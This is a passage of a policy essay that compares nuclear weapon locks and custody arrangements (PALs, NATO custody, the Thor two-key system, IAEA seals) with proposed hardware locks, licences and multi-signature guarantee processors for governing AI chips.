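Before PALs existed, anyone who held an atomic bomb could detonate it. President Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one, so he kept the weapons away from the military, in the custody of a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, Knight-Boyle explains. The worry extended to the top ranks. General Horace Wade later said he used to fear that his commander at SAC, Thomas Power, was unstable and had the means to launch the force. Locks let the government give the military the weapons while withholding the ability to use them.

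France had a more urgent version of this problem in April 1961, when a group of generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian Sahara. According to the usual account, the government ordered its staff to explode the device so that the rebels could not take it, and they did so on 25 April. The revolt collapsed within a day or so. A good lock, with its code in Paris, would have given de Gaulle another option, because it would have had to hold for only a few days. But if the generals had won, they would have become the government and acquired the codes and the laboratories, so the lock could not have bound them.

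So a lock can bind generals if they have no access to the codes, but the United States has often given them access. In 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not contact him in time. Kennedy kept these instructions, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders in force until 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Later governments withdrew these powers in stages, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

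A president could still give up control in the middle of a war. According to Blair and colleagues, a limited strike needs only a selective code, which unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. But a president who feared losing contact might also release the universal unlock code, which opens every missile. Military command centres could then order further strikes without him, and a submarine crew that had lost contact could launch its missiles alone. Taking this power back would be slow, because the National Security Agency would have to issue new codes and couriers would have to carry them to every missile base and submarine. Changing the codes often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines might need weeks to return to port.

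Like a launch officer, the president does not carry the unlock codes and could not bypass a lock himself. His power comes entirely from the third condition, because he can order the people who have the codes to release them. They must refuse an illegal order, but disobeying a legal one in wartime can carry the death penalty.

Officials who distrusted a president's judgement have had no lock to use against him. In 1974 Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if Donald Trump gave such an order. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates would not have had to follow either instruction.

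A president cannot lock out a successor either. Each new president takes command of the people who set the codes, and may keep or replace the existing guidance on nuclear use. An outgoing president could order crews to disable some weapons, but the successor could order the factory to rebuild them.

Congress could in principle change this by requiring a second code from an official whom the president cannot dismiss. A president acting alone would then meet all three conditions. The political scientist George Quester asked Congress whether it could control a president more tightly without weakening deterrence or control over the military (reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Finger on the Nuclear Button*, 2019). Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, called for major changes to restrain a president who wanted to strike first without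 apparent cause. But the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2020) finds that practically every nuclear-armed state leaves the decision to a single head of state. There is therefore little experience with locks that bind a national leader.

The argument's conclusion needs a small correction, because a lock can bind even a powerful person or office within a state, as long as the rest of the state keeps the codes and the means of removal from them. It cannot bind the state when the state's institutions agree to remove the lock, or when one institution can force the others to comply.

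### Which chip owners resemble a missile crew

The same three conditions show whom an operating licence could bind. The table assumes that an American chipmaker or regulator issues the licences.

| Party | Lacks the key? | Unable to bypass? | Unable to order removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI company | Yes | Uncertain, but it risks prosecution | Yes, though it can lobby |
| Foreign company with American chips | Yes | Uncertain, and depends partly on its host state | Yes |
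| US government | No, if it holds the keys or can demand them | No, since it could compel the maker to help | No |
| State making its own chips | No | No | No |

An American AI company is the closest match to the missile crew, because it would depend on someone else for permission and could not lawfully remove the lock. Bypassing the lock might be technically possible, since the company has its chips all year and employs skilled engineers. But it would have to hide the work from its staff, its suppliers and the government, and if caught, it could lose its supply of chips and its freedom to operate. A lock that delays the company and leaves evidence of tampering might therefore be enough, just as an early PAL only had to hold until troops arrived.

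The comparison between launch officers and companies that buy AI chips has limits. The Air Force chose its launch officers, owned their equipment and could order them to accept a new panel. A company buys its own chips and may look for another supplier if it dislikes the lock. It can also influence the law, which a launch officer has little chance of doing.

If an American agency held the licence keys, it could approve the government's own computing projects. Leaving the keys with a private chipmaker would constrain the government only if the law prevented it from demanding them. Congress might give the keys for government chips to an independent office, but that would resemble the idea of a second code for the president, which has not been tried. A state that designs and makes its own chips would not need a licence from anyone else and could leave the mechanism out.

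Licences also share a problem with the destruct systems that the United States declined to put on its missiles. Whoever controls the issuing office could shut down many chips remotely by refusing to renew their licences. A government that depended on those chips for military or intelligence work would have good reason to exempt itself.

Even a lock on a private company's chips would restrain the company only if the office issuing the licences wanted it to. SAC cared more about launching on time than about preventing an unauthorised launch, so it left the code where every crew could see it. A licensing agency that feared blame for a failed data centre could similarly issue ten-year licences or renew them automatically, leaving every chip with a working lock that hardly restricted the company using it.

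## The case that the locks bound other states

Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered weapons assigned to NATO, not the missiles and bombers that the United States kept at home under its own command. Many of the NATO weapons were in other countries, and some were loaded on aircraft that foreign pilots would fly. Defenders of the nuclear precedent can accept that no lock binds a state that has the codes and the laboratories, but they reply that West Germany, Italy and Turkey had neither. These were sovereign states with armies and American weapons on their territory, and the United States was to keep the codes. On this view, the PAL was originally a supplier's lock on hardware in another country, and an operating licence on an exported chip resembles that use more than the code panel in a Minuteman launch centre does.

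### American custody before the locks

In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in a war. According to a declassified Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute (2015), American troops held the warheads, as American law required, while the host state provided the storage sites, housed the American detachment, and guarded the perimeter against saboteurs and enemy forces. The Pentagon's test of custody was whether getting a weapon without authorisation would take "an act of force".

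For slower weapons, the custodians could simply withhold a part instead of using a lock. An Honest John rocket could stand ready with its warhead attached while an American held the arming plug, without which the warhead could not detonate. He inserted it only after receiving and authenticating the order to fire. The Nike Hercules, an anti-aircraft missile, had to be ready at all times, so the Americans kept its arming plug and motor igniters and controlled the firing console.

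This did not work for weapons that had to leave within minutes. By early 1960, NATO's supreme commander had authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft ready to take off in fifteen minutes, and some aircraft already carried bombs. Removing a part from a Jupiter missile would have delayed its launch too long and might have made it less safe. American control of a Jupiter at launch therefore depended on an agreement between governments and on the American officer who took part.

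Members of Congress doubted that this counted as custody. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft was already joint possession, which the law did not allow. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States kept possession until the aircraft took off. The State and Defense Departments believed that custody could continue in flight as long as the pilot flew under strict rules. The lock later offered a way around this dispute because it let an American control the bomb without standing next to it.

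### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, Holifield and four other members of Congress went to see the arrangements. They visited fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to a State Department summary published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them.

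The best-known story from the trip is about an American sentry. An account that Bellovin quotes on his Columbia University page describes alert aircraft in Germany and Turkey that were loaded with working nuclear weapons and had foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old with a carbine. Agnew asked the sentry at the German base what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. In the version Agnew gave in a documentary, described by Burr (2014) in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, the sentry was unsure what to do. Either way, Agnew wanted the sentry to ruin the weapon before anyone could use it, which tamper response would later do automatically.

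The story comes from one man's memory, and its details are hazy, according to the account Bellovin quotes. Documents from the time support its main point. The committee called American custody "fictional". It recommended at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, American vehicles always on hand to evacuate warheads, an independent American means of destroying them, and new ways of arming weapons to prevent misuse. It also opposed building five sites for fifteen Jupiter missiles in Turkey, because the sites would be vulnerable and the country was politically unstable.

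The State Department official who summarised the report wrote that its authors, who had been arguing for a year that American custody was too loose, had found "what many of them hoped to find". But the Pentagon's own history confirms that allied aircraft stood on alert with American bombs, so the disagreement was about whether a few American guards were enough.

### From Agnew's proposal to Kennedy's order

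Holifield described the origin of the lock at a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. He said that in some countries the United States had been left with "just a token custody". During the trip, Agnew had suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, in case someone seized the weapons or there was "a Colonel's Revolt". Agnew set out the idea in a memorandum in January 1961, and the committee sent its report to the president the following month.

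Kennedy stopped sending warheads for allied forces soon after he took office, when about 500 were already in Europe. On 6 April 1961 the White House issued a directive on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* shows that it issued another directive the same day on deploying missiles to Turkey. That deployment went ahead despite the committee's objections.

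Officials spent the next year working out what a lock could achieve. In the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), the department lawyer John Pender pointed out that a lock would not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, but "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure", because the ally could not fire it. This is probably the best short statement of how a lock might bind another state.

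That October, Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Kennedy the findings of a Pentagon task force, which appear in the National Security Archive's *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. The task force thought weapons meant for American forces were adequately protected against seizure, but it recommended further measures for weapons assigned to allied forces. So although the task force was less alarmed than Congress, it also saw more danger in the weapons that allies would use.

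Kennedy allowed deliveries to resume before any of these weapons had a lock. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, explained the decision to senior members of Holifield's committee on 1 May 1962, according to the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962). The United States would send roughly a thousand more warheads: 125 for aircraft, 420 for the battlefield and 480 for air defence. That would bring the total for allied forces to about 1,580 by July. Gilpatric conceded that the United States had put "the cart before the horse" by selling its allies aircraft and missiles first, which committed it to supplying the warheads. By then, withholding them would have looked like bad faith.

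The locks would come later, starting with the Jupiters, and Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being. The officials also preferred not to publicise how custody worked on alert aircraft until the locks had made custody more effective. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the deliveries amounted to spreading nuclear weapons to more countries. Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, replied that NATO might otherwise break up into separate national nuclear forces.

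Five weeks later Kennedy signed the order to install PALs. The memo from Wiesner, his science adviser, had given him five options, which the White House attached to the order. The narrowest covered the Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, by then normally four per squadron. Wiesner estimated that this could be finished by June 1963. The second option added the other weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain, which the third included. The last two added weapons for American forces in NATO commands. Kennedy chose the widest option, which included aircraft carriers in European waters and would take until August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest priority for national resources.

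### Were allies the original target?

In his 2004 talk, Bellovin lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies as threats that a PAL guards against, and marks allies as the original motivation. Wiesner's options support this account, since all five included weapons for allied forces and only two included weapons for American forces.

Even people who disliked locks in general accepted them in some places. Holifield's committee wanted PALs in Europe, but objected to putting them on American ships and on other weapons wholly in American hands because they might cause delay for no benefit. General Lyman Lemnitzer, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that he shared this concern. But he accepted that locks had a purpose in certain areas, and said the first aim should be to prevent other nationals from misusing a weapon.

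Two pieces of evidence count against this. At the February 1961 briefing recorded by the State Department, Marvin Stern of the Pentagon said that awareness of command problems in the United States had led to the permissive link. He had Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic fleet in mind, and thought the same principles "could be applied in NATO Europe". Sandia National Laboratories also dates its first PAL to 1960, and Holifield said his committee had asked Agnew and another scientist to look into such devices that year. So the idea probably existed before Agnew met the sentry.

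Kennedy's choice of the widest option also shows that he did not think of PALs only as a defence against allies. The National Security Archive's summary of the records quotes two dangers, "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", and the second could involve an American. There may also have been a diplomatic reason. Holifield complained that officials at the White House and the State and Defense Departments wanted uniform treatment across NATO. Locking only the weapons meant for allies would have signalled that the United States did not trust them.

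The claim that PALs were invented because of allies is therefore too strong, but allies were the main reason that Congress pressed for them and that Europe got them first. That is enough for the defenders' case, which depends on how the United States used the locks rather than on who first thought of them.

### The Jupiters in October 1962

When the Cuban missile crisis began, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey were due to get locks first but did not yet have them. Turkey controlled the missiles, while the warheads were American. As he prepared to announce a blockade of Cuba, Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would respond by attacking the Jupiters and that someone in Turkey would then fire them.

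Kennedy had already told Paul Nitze, an assistant defense secretary, to have new orders sent to the Americans at the sites. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* recounts what happened when he checked on 22 October. Nitze said the Joint Chiefs considered their existing orders sufficient and believed a Soviet nuclear attack would require them to carry out the European Defense Plan immediately. Kennedy asked what that plan was, and Nitze told him it was nuclear war. Kennedy replied that they should not "accept the Chiefs' word on that one" and insisted on a new order.

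Within an hour, General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent NATO's commander an urgent message that nobody was to fire the Jupiters in Turkey or Italy without specific authorisation from the president. If the missiles came under attack and anyone tried to fire them, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons". The order matched the advice Agnew had given the sentry.

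The episode shows why Kennedy wanted locks. If the codes had been in Washington, he would not have had to wonder whether a standing order had reached every site, or whether the people there would follow it under attack. The episode is weaker evidence that locks bound Turkey, because the missiles had none. The restraint on Turkey came from Americans who were close enough to the warheads to wreck them. Kennedy also worried at least as much about those Americans as about the Turks, because he thought the Americans might fire if they believed the United States was under attack.

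As their owner, the United States could simply withdraw the Jupiters, the weapons in Turkey that had seemed to need locks most urgently. To help end the crisis, it secretly promised the Soviet Union that it would remove them from Turkey within four or five months. According to the Wilson Center, it had to remove the Italian ones too, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous, and the process was not easy. The National Security Archive's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Cuban Missile Crisis Endgame* (2023) dates the dismantling to April 1963, two months before Wiesner's target for finishing the locks on the missiles.

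### Greece and Turkey in 1974

A host state is most dangerous to its supplier when it wants the weapon for its own conflict. This may have happened in 1974. Bellovin reports on his Columbia University page that an armed dispute broke out between two NATO members, and that military commanders in these countries wanted the American nuclear weapons that were stationed there. During the dispute, Schlesinger, the defense secretary, learned how many tactical weapons still had no PAL.

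Bellovin's source does not name the countries, but Bellovin presumes they were Greece and Turkey. That fits the date, since Turkey invaded Cyprus that July after a coup backed by the Greek junta. In a 2004 talk, Bellovin gave a different version, in which the army and the air force of one of the two countries confronted each other over the weapons. The stories could describe separate incidents or be garbled versions of the same one. Both are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of what any Greek or Turkish officer intended.

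If the outline is right, the incident supports the defenders by showing that the danger Congress feared in 1960 was real and came from allies whose governments had agreed to American custody. Schlesinger's alarm also shows that he thought a lock would have made a difference. But commanders wanted the weapons, many of which had no PAL, and in neither version of the story did anyone take one. Something other than a lock must have protected the unlocked weapons, perhaps the American guards, the consequences of breaking with the United States, or second thoughts.

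The locks probably did little to constrain other states in earlier years either, because installation was slow. Even in 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which offered little protection against an army with weeks to work on them.

No host state is known to have seized an American weapon, with or without a PAL, so there is no clean test of the locks against a host. Defenders of the locks can cite Pender's point that a lock works by making theft pointless, so if the locks worked, we would expect no thefts. A host government might also have been unsure which weapons had locks, so the locked ones could have helped to protect the rest. This is plausible, but the record would look the same if the locks had contributed nothing and the guards and the alliance had prevented theft on their own.

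### Incirlik since 2016

The question came up again in July 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. The United States does not say where it keeps its nuclear bombs in Europe, but outside analysts believed about fifty were in underground vaults at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey. The Turkish authorities cut off outside power to the base for several days and arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of helping the plotters.

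Analysts who wanted the bombs removed pointed out that a PAL only delays the use of a seized bomb, and that a hostile Turkish government could surround the base for as long as it liked. Those who wanted to keep the bombs there answered that they had locks, vaults and American guards, and that removing them would damage relations with an ally for little gain. The debate resumed in October 2019, when Turkish troops entered northern Syria and American officials reportedly reviewed plans for taking the bombs out.

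The bombs at Incirlik were much safer than those Agnew saw in 1960. They were in vaults, not on Turkish aircraft, and their locks were probably much better. Yet the debate was mostly about whether to evacuate them. A hostile host would have been much less worrying if everyone had been confident that a PAL could hold against a state indefinitely. Planning to remove the bombs makes sense if the lock is meant to protect them only until the owner can get them back.

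### The analogy with exported chips

Supporters of chip locks can argue that they would work as nuclear weapon locks did with allies. In 1962 the United States wanted its allies to have nuclear weapons close at hand, but did not want them to use the weapons for their own purposes, so it let them hold the weapons and kept the code. With an operating licence, the United States could likewise let a foreign company run American chips while an American issuer kept the key. The buyer would get conditional use, as the allied squadron did, and if a host government seized the data centre, the chips would stop working when their licences ran out.

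This comparison fits better than the one with the missile crew because a foreign government, unlike an American officer, does not obey the state that sets the code. The supplier has to rely on the lock and on whatever else it can do from outside. The comparison also avoids the sceptics' main objection, because the lock is meant to bind a state that depends on imported chips, not the United States or a state that makes its own.

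The main objection is that the PAL was backed by many other controls. The Pentagon history posted by the Nautilus Institute records rules, set in 1955 and 1957, that applied before any weapon had a PAL. The United States could keep no more weapons in a foreign country than it could quickly remove in an emergency, and American forces had to be able to withdraw them immediately, at any time. If the aircraft or missiles meant to carry the weapons left the country, the weapons had to leave too. The United States also needed a diplomatic agreement with the host before sending any.

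The host states never owned the weapons either. Taylor, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* (1962), reported that his staff had concluded the president could transfer weapons to allies if hostilities broke out. Until such a transfer, the weapons remained American, so if the United States had recovered one, it would have been taking back its own property from a country that had agreed not to take it.

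| Condition | American weapons in host states | Exported AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier keeps ownership | Yes, until a wartime transfer | No, the buyer owns them |
| Supplier's guards are on site | Yes, though sometimes only one | No |
| Numbers are small | About 1,580 for allied forces in mid-1962 | No, one buyer may have many thousands |
| Supplier can take the hardware back | Yes, and it did with the Jupiters | Rarely, and only with the host's help |
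| Supplier keeps back something essential | Yes, an arming plug or a code | Only if the chip needs a licence |
| Host has no other supplier | Mostly, in 1962 | Depends on the state and the year |

The first four conditions mostly do not hold for chips. The smuggler in the Malaysian case ordered 2,400 of them, more than the number of warheads the United States planned to have in Europe for allied forces in the summer of 1962. No Americans guard a foreign company's data centre, and no troops would come to recover the chips if the licence check failed. A chip lock would therefore have to resist tampering for the rest of the chip's useful life, whereas a PAL had to resist it only until help came.

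A chip lock can also fail more often than a warhead lock and still be useful. A single stolen warhead could destroy a city, so a PAL that failed once in a thousand attempts might be intolerable. One unlocked chip adds almost nothing to a state's ability to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips working together. A lock that was slow and expensive to bypass on each chip could therefore be worth having even if a skilled laboratory could always defeat it. This advantage would disappear if the laboratory found a method it could easily repeat on every other chip, as a firmware flaw might allow.

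An exporter could restore some of the missing conditions by changing what it sells. If an American company kept title to the chips and ran the foreign data centre itself, its staff on site could report tampering, and the host government would have to seize the chips before it could tamper with them. This would be much closer to the arrangement in West Germany, although there would be no armed guards and a data centre is harder to remove than a bomb. The company could still stop issuing licences as soon as it lost control of the building.

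For chips that a foreign company owns outright, the supplier's strongest remaining leverage is control over the next delivery. The United States had similar leverage over its allies through the missiles that would carry the warheads. In 1962, a member of the Joint Committee asked Lemnitzer whether the United States could stop Italy from buying fifty Honest John or Pershing missiles. Lemnitzer said it had "a complete veto", because the Defense Department acted as the purchasing agent. But he expected the United States to lose some of this control once Britain or France could supply such weapons, because an ally that wanted its own nuclear force could then go to them instead.

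## The case for mechanisms that no single state controls

The United States could keep the codes to its weapons in Europe because its allies accepted American custody and relied on America for their defence. Rivals have no such relationship. China would be unlikely to run its most important data centres on chips that Washington could switch off, and the United States would be just as reluctant to rely on chips that Beijing could switch off. Some researchers therefore think rivals need a device that binds each of them equally, or one that exposes cheating early enough for the others to respond.

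A chip whose rules change only when several states sign would meet two of the sceptics' three conditions for a lock that binds, because a state acting alone lacks the code and cannot order the others to sign. But that state still has the chips and its own laboratories, so the lock's effectiveness depends largely on whether the state can bypass it.

### A second processor that checks the first

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that every major power should be confident that no power could break the agreed rules alone. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) worked out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first of three reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

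One design puts the AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure. Data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor on their way in and out, so it can inspect them and hold them back. A PAL checks only whether someone has entered the right code, whereas the guarantee processor checks the work the chip is being used for. Its rules are in firmware, so the signatories can change them without replacing the hardware.

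Suppose several states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip. But a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the chips must send their counts along with the results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) shows why a single running total would fail. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, counting its own work twice.

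Their solution is for each processor to keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed. When a list arrives from another chip, the processor keeps the higher number for each entry:

A: 2,000 + B: 1,000 = 3,000

A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes of data the chips normally exchange.

A developer could also try to cheat by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model, and disguising it as training data for a new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could certify data from outside, or that the system could delay large amounts of uncertified data. With a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and more than two years.

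The guarantee processor can use its count in two ways. It can sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or the developer's code, which is a form of remote attestation. It can also enforce the limit by stopping the run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) calls agreements that rely on signed statements verification-based, and those in which the chips themselves block forbidden work "ruleset-based".

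The enclosure protects both processors. One option is to run a conductive mesh through its walls and monitor the mesh for the electrical changes that cutting it would cause. The tamper response then erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign statements. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. A ruleset-based agreement needs the chip to be destroyed, because otherwise the holder could remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger the destruction remotely. This addresses the main objection to destruct systems on missiles.

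The device's design would be public, unlike a PAL's. The United States could keep its lock designs secret because nobody else had to trust them. A rival would want its own engineers to read the plans and the code, and to check that the device did not spy on the rival's work or contain a hidden switch.

Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which would be one source of evidence about its work. They estimate that, once a manufacturer starts work, chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. Adapting the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre might be quicker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, rates flexHEG verification as still needing research and development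 and shared control over training runs as speculative.

### Three signatories and two signatures

Suppose states A, B and C govern the chips together. Each state keeps a private key, and the factory puts the three matching public keys into every guarantee processor. A state that approves new firmware signs the firmware's digital fingerprint. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against the public keys, counts at most one from each state, and installs the firmware once enough states have signed. The states never combine their private keys, whereas in secret sharing the officers combine their pieces into one code, which somebody then knows.

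Under a two-of-three rule, A and B can raise the limit on training runs or lower it, whatever C thinks. C cannot loosen the rule by itself, even on chips that it owns and keeps in its own data centres. Nor can it block a change. If an update needs *k* signatures from *n* states, then:

states needed to block = *n* − *k* + 1

With three states and two signatures, blocking takes two states.

This leaves C exposed. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one state. An update can also change the list of states whose signatures count, so A and B could remove C from the list and keep governing C's chips without giving it a vote. Aarne and Petrie would allow different signature rules for different kinds of update, so the designers could require all three signatures for any change to the list.

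Requiring all three signatures for everything would protect C, but it would also let any state block the repair of a serious flaw. The danger is greater if the firmware expires, as it would in most versions of the proposal. An expiry date, perhaps every three months, forces holders to install new rules because the chip stops working if they don't, but it also lets one state shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. A state that had secretly found a bypass could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

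In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every state must sign a change to the rules, but a majority can extend the life of the existing firmware.

| Decision | Two of three sign | All three sign | All three for changes, two for extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen or tighten a rule | Any two states | All three together | All three together |
| Block a change | Any two states | Any one state | Any one state |
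| Let the firmware expire by refusing to sign | Any two states | Any one state | Any two states |

If one state could extend the firmware alone, it could agree to a stricter rule in public and then extend the old rule for its own data centres. Its chips could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension required two signatures, the state could do this only with the second signatory's cooperation.

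Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over changes. A veto would protect them from each other, but the rules could never become stricter than the signatory that wanted the loosest rules would accept. The signature rule affects only which firmware the chips accept, so under any of these arrangements a state acting alone can still delay an update until the old version expires, try to open the enclosures in its own data centres, or build chips without the device.

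### Two keys for the Thor missiles

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear weapons in a simpler way. Between 1959 and 1963, sixty American Thor missiles stood in eastern England. British crews manned them, while Americans kept custody of the warheads and also maintained them, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. Launching a nuclear strike took two physical keys. The British key started the missile's launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead (Twigge and Scott, 2000, *The Other Other Missiles of October*). Each squadron received orders through two channels, one from Strategic Air Command and the other from the Air Ministry in London.

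Either government could therefore stop a strike by withholding its order. If the keys worked as intended, neither could carry one out alone, because launching the missile took the British key and arming the warhead took the American one.

In practice, the British veto was stronger than the American one. Twigge and Scott think it almost inconceivable that the only American involved in a launch could have overridden the British crew. But the United States never put PALs on the Thors, and British crews might have found a way to arm the warheads. In 1960 a British launch officer armed one by accident when he leaned on the American keyway, and engineers had to fix the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that working out ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", though nothing suggests that any crew meant to use them.

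The British had the better position because they operated the missiles. A state with flexHEG chips in its own data centres would have a similar advantage. It could always stop using the chips, while the other signatories would depend on the enclosure to prevent it from using them in forbidden ways.

The two-key system was also a substitute for keeping the warheads and missiles apart. Under the original plan, the Americans would have stored the warheads separately until a crisis. Preparing the missiles would have taken 57 hours if the warheads were at Lakenheath, or 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a major Soviet attack. A decision in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently cut the time to fifteen minutes. A paper for the American secretary of state, Christian Herter, objected that holding one key was a poor basis for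 claiming exclusive custody, because Britain held the other and could make the same claim.

The Thor missile arrangement shows that two governments can each accept a veto held by the other. But Britain and the United States were close allies, both had people at every site, and they had to agree only on whether to launch. The signatories of a flexHEG agreement might be rivals, and they would have to keep agreeing on rules for machines in daily use.

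### Catching a cheat instead of stopping one

A more modest approach is to ensure that other states find out when one breaks the rules, without trying to prevent it. The flexHEG researchers have moved partly in this direction. The 2024 memo called for a device that nobody could bypass, even by sophisticated tampering, without ruining the chip. The device was meant to make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary.

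By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to repair it or to exploit it. States would also have to trust that the enclosure, the firmware and the update process were all practically flawless before anyone had used them widely. Petrie and colleagues therefore accept that early devices would need occasional physical inspections, and that inspectors would need a list of the chips' owners and locations.

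Inspections make tamper evidence useful. An enclosure that only has to show traces of interference probably needs no battery and no mechanism for destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data centres with two to ten person-years of work, with the aim of having a design ready to deploy within one to three years.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on who is trying to open it. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers:

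| Adversary | Likely methods | What the protection must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded groups in permissive countries | Physical attacks on selected chips, such as disrupting the power supply during a check | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
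| States with semiconductor laboratories | Probing or rewiring individual chips, or planting a flaw during manufacture | Leave evidence that others can find |

Ansari sets a lower standard for states, even though they are the strongest adversaries, reasoning that a state could probably defeat the protection on some chips but would find it implausibly expensive to work through thousands of them one at a time. A method that technicians could repeat cheaply would undermine this reasoning. Ansari considers a flaw planted during manufacture the more serious threat, because it could affect a whole production run.

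Simple arithmetic shows what inspections could add. Suppose a state has 100,000 registered chips and tampers with 1,000 of them, or 1 percent. Inspectors examine 300 chips at random. If tampering always leaves a trace that they can recognise, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the state tampers with only ten chips, the same inspection has about a 3 percent chance of finding one. Aarne and Petrie point out that compromising a single device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Random inspections would therefore work much better against a secret training run that needed thousands of chips than against the theft of a model.

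### What a seal does

Ansari compares this standard with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared material, visit sites, and use cameras and seals to monitor equipment between visits.

A common type of seal is a wire closed inside a small metal cap. An inspector threads the wire through the fittings on a door or container, so that nobody can open it without cutting the wire or damaging the cap. Anyone with wire cutters can break the seal, but hiding the break is much harder because the inside of each cap has unique marks, which the agency records beforehand. When inspectors later remove the seal, they can compare the marks to check that nobody has swapped it for a copy.

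North Korea showed the limits of IAEA monitoring in 2002. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. In December, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras at its reactor, its reprocessing plant, and a storage pond containing about 8,000 spent fuel rods. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. In October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

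The seals worked as intended, and other governments knew almost immediately that North Korea had access to the fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium. But those governments failed to prevent the first test nearly four years later. The seals also could not detect enrichment, because inspectors can seal only the equipment they know about. Seals on registered AI chips would likewise not reveal an undeclared data centre.

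Chips would be harder to safeguard than nuclear material in at least one respect. Ansari notes that nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, while a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. A broken seal on a chip might also give much less warning. North Korea still had to extract plutonium from the rods and build a weapon, but a state with a working data centre might start a forbidden training run the same day.

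### Who would make the device?

A rival might suspect that a guarantee processor designed in America or made in Taiwan contained a backdoor. Publishing the design would only partly reassure the rival, because the factory could depart from it.

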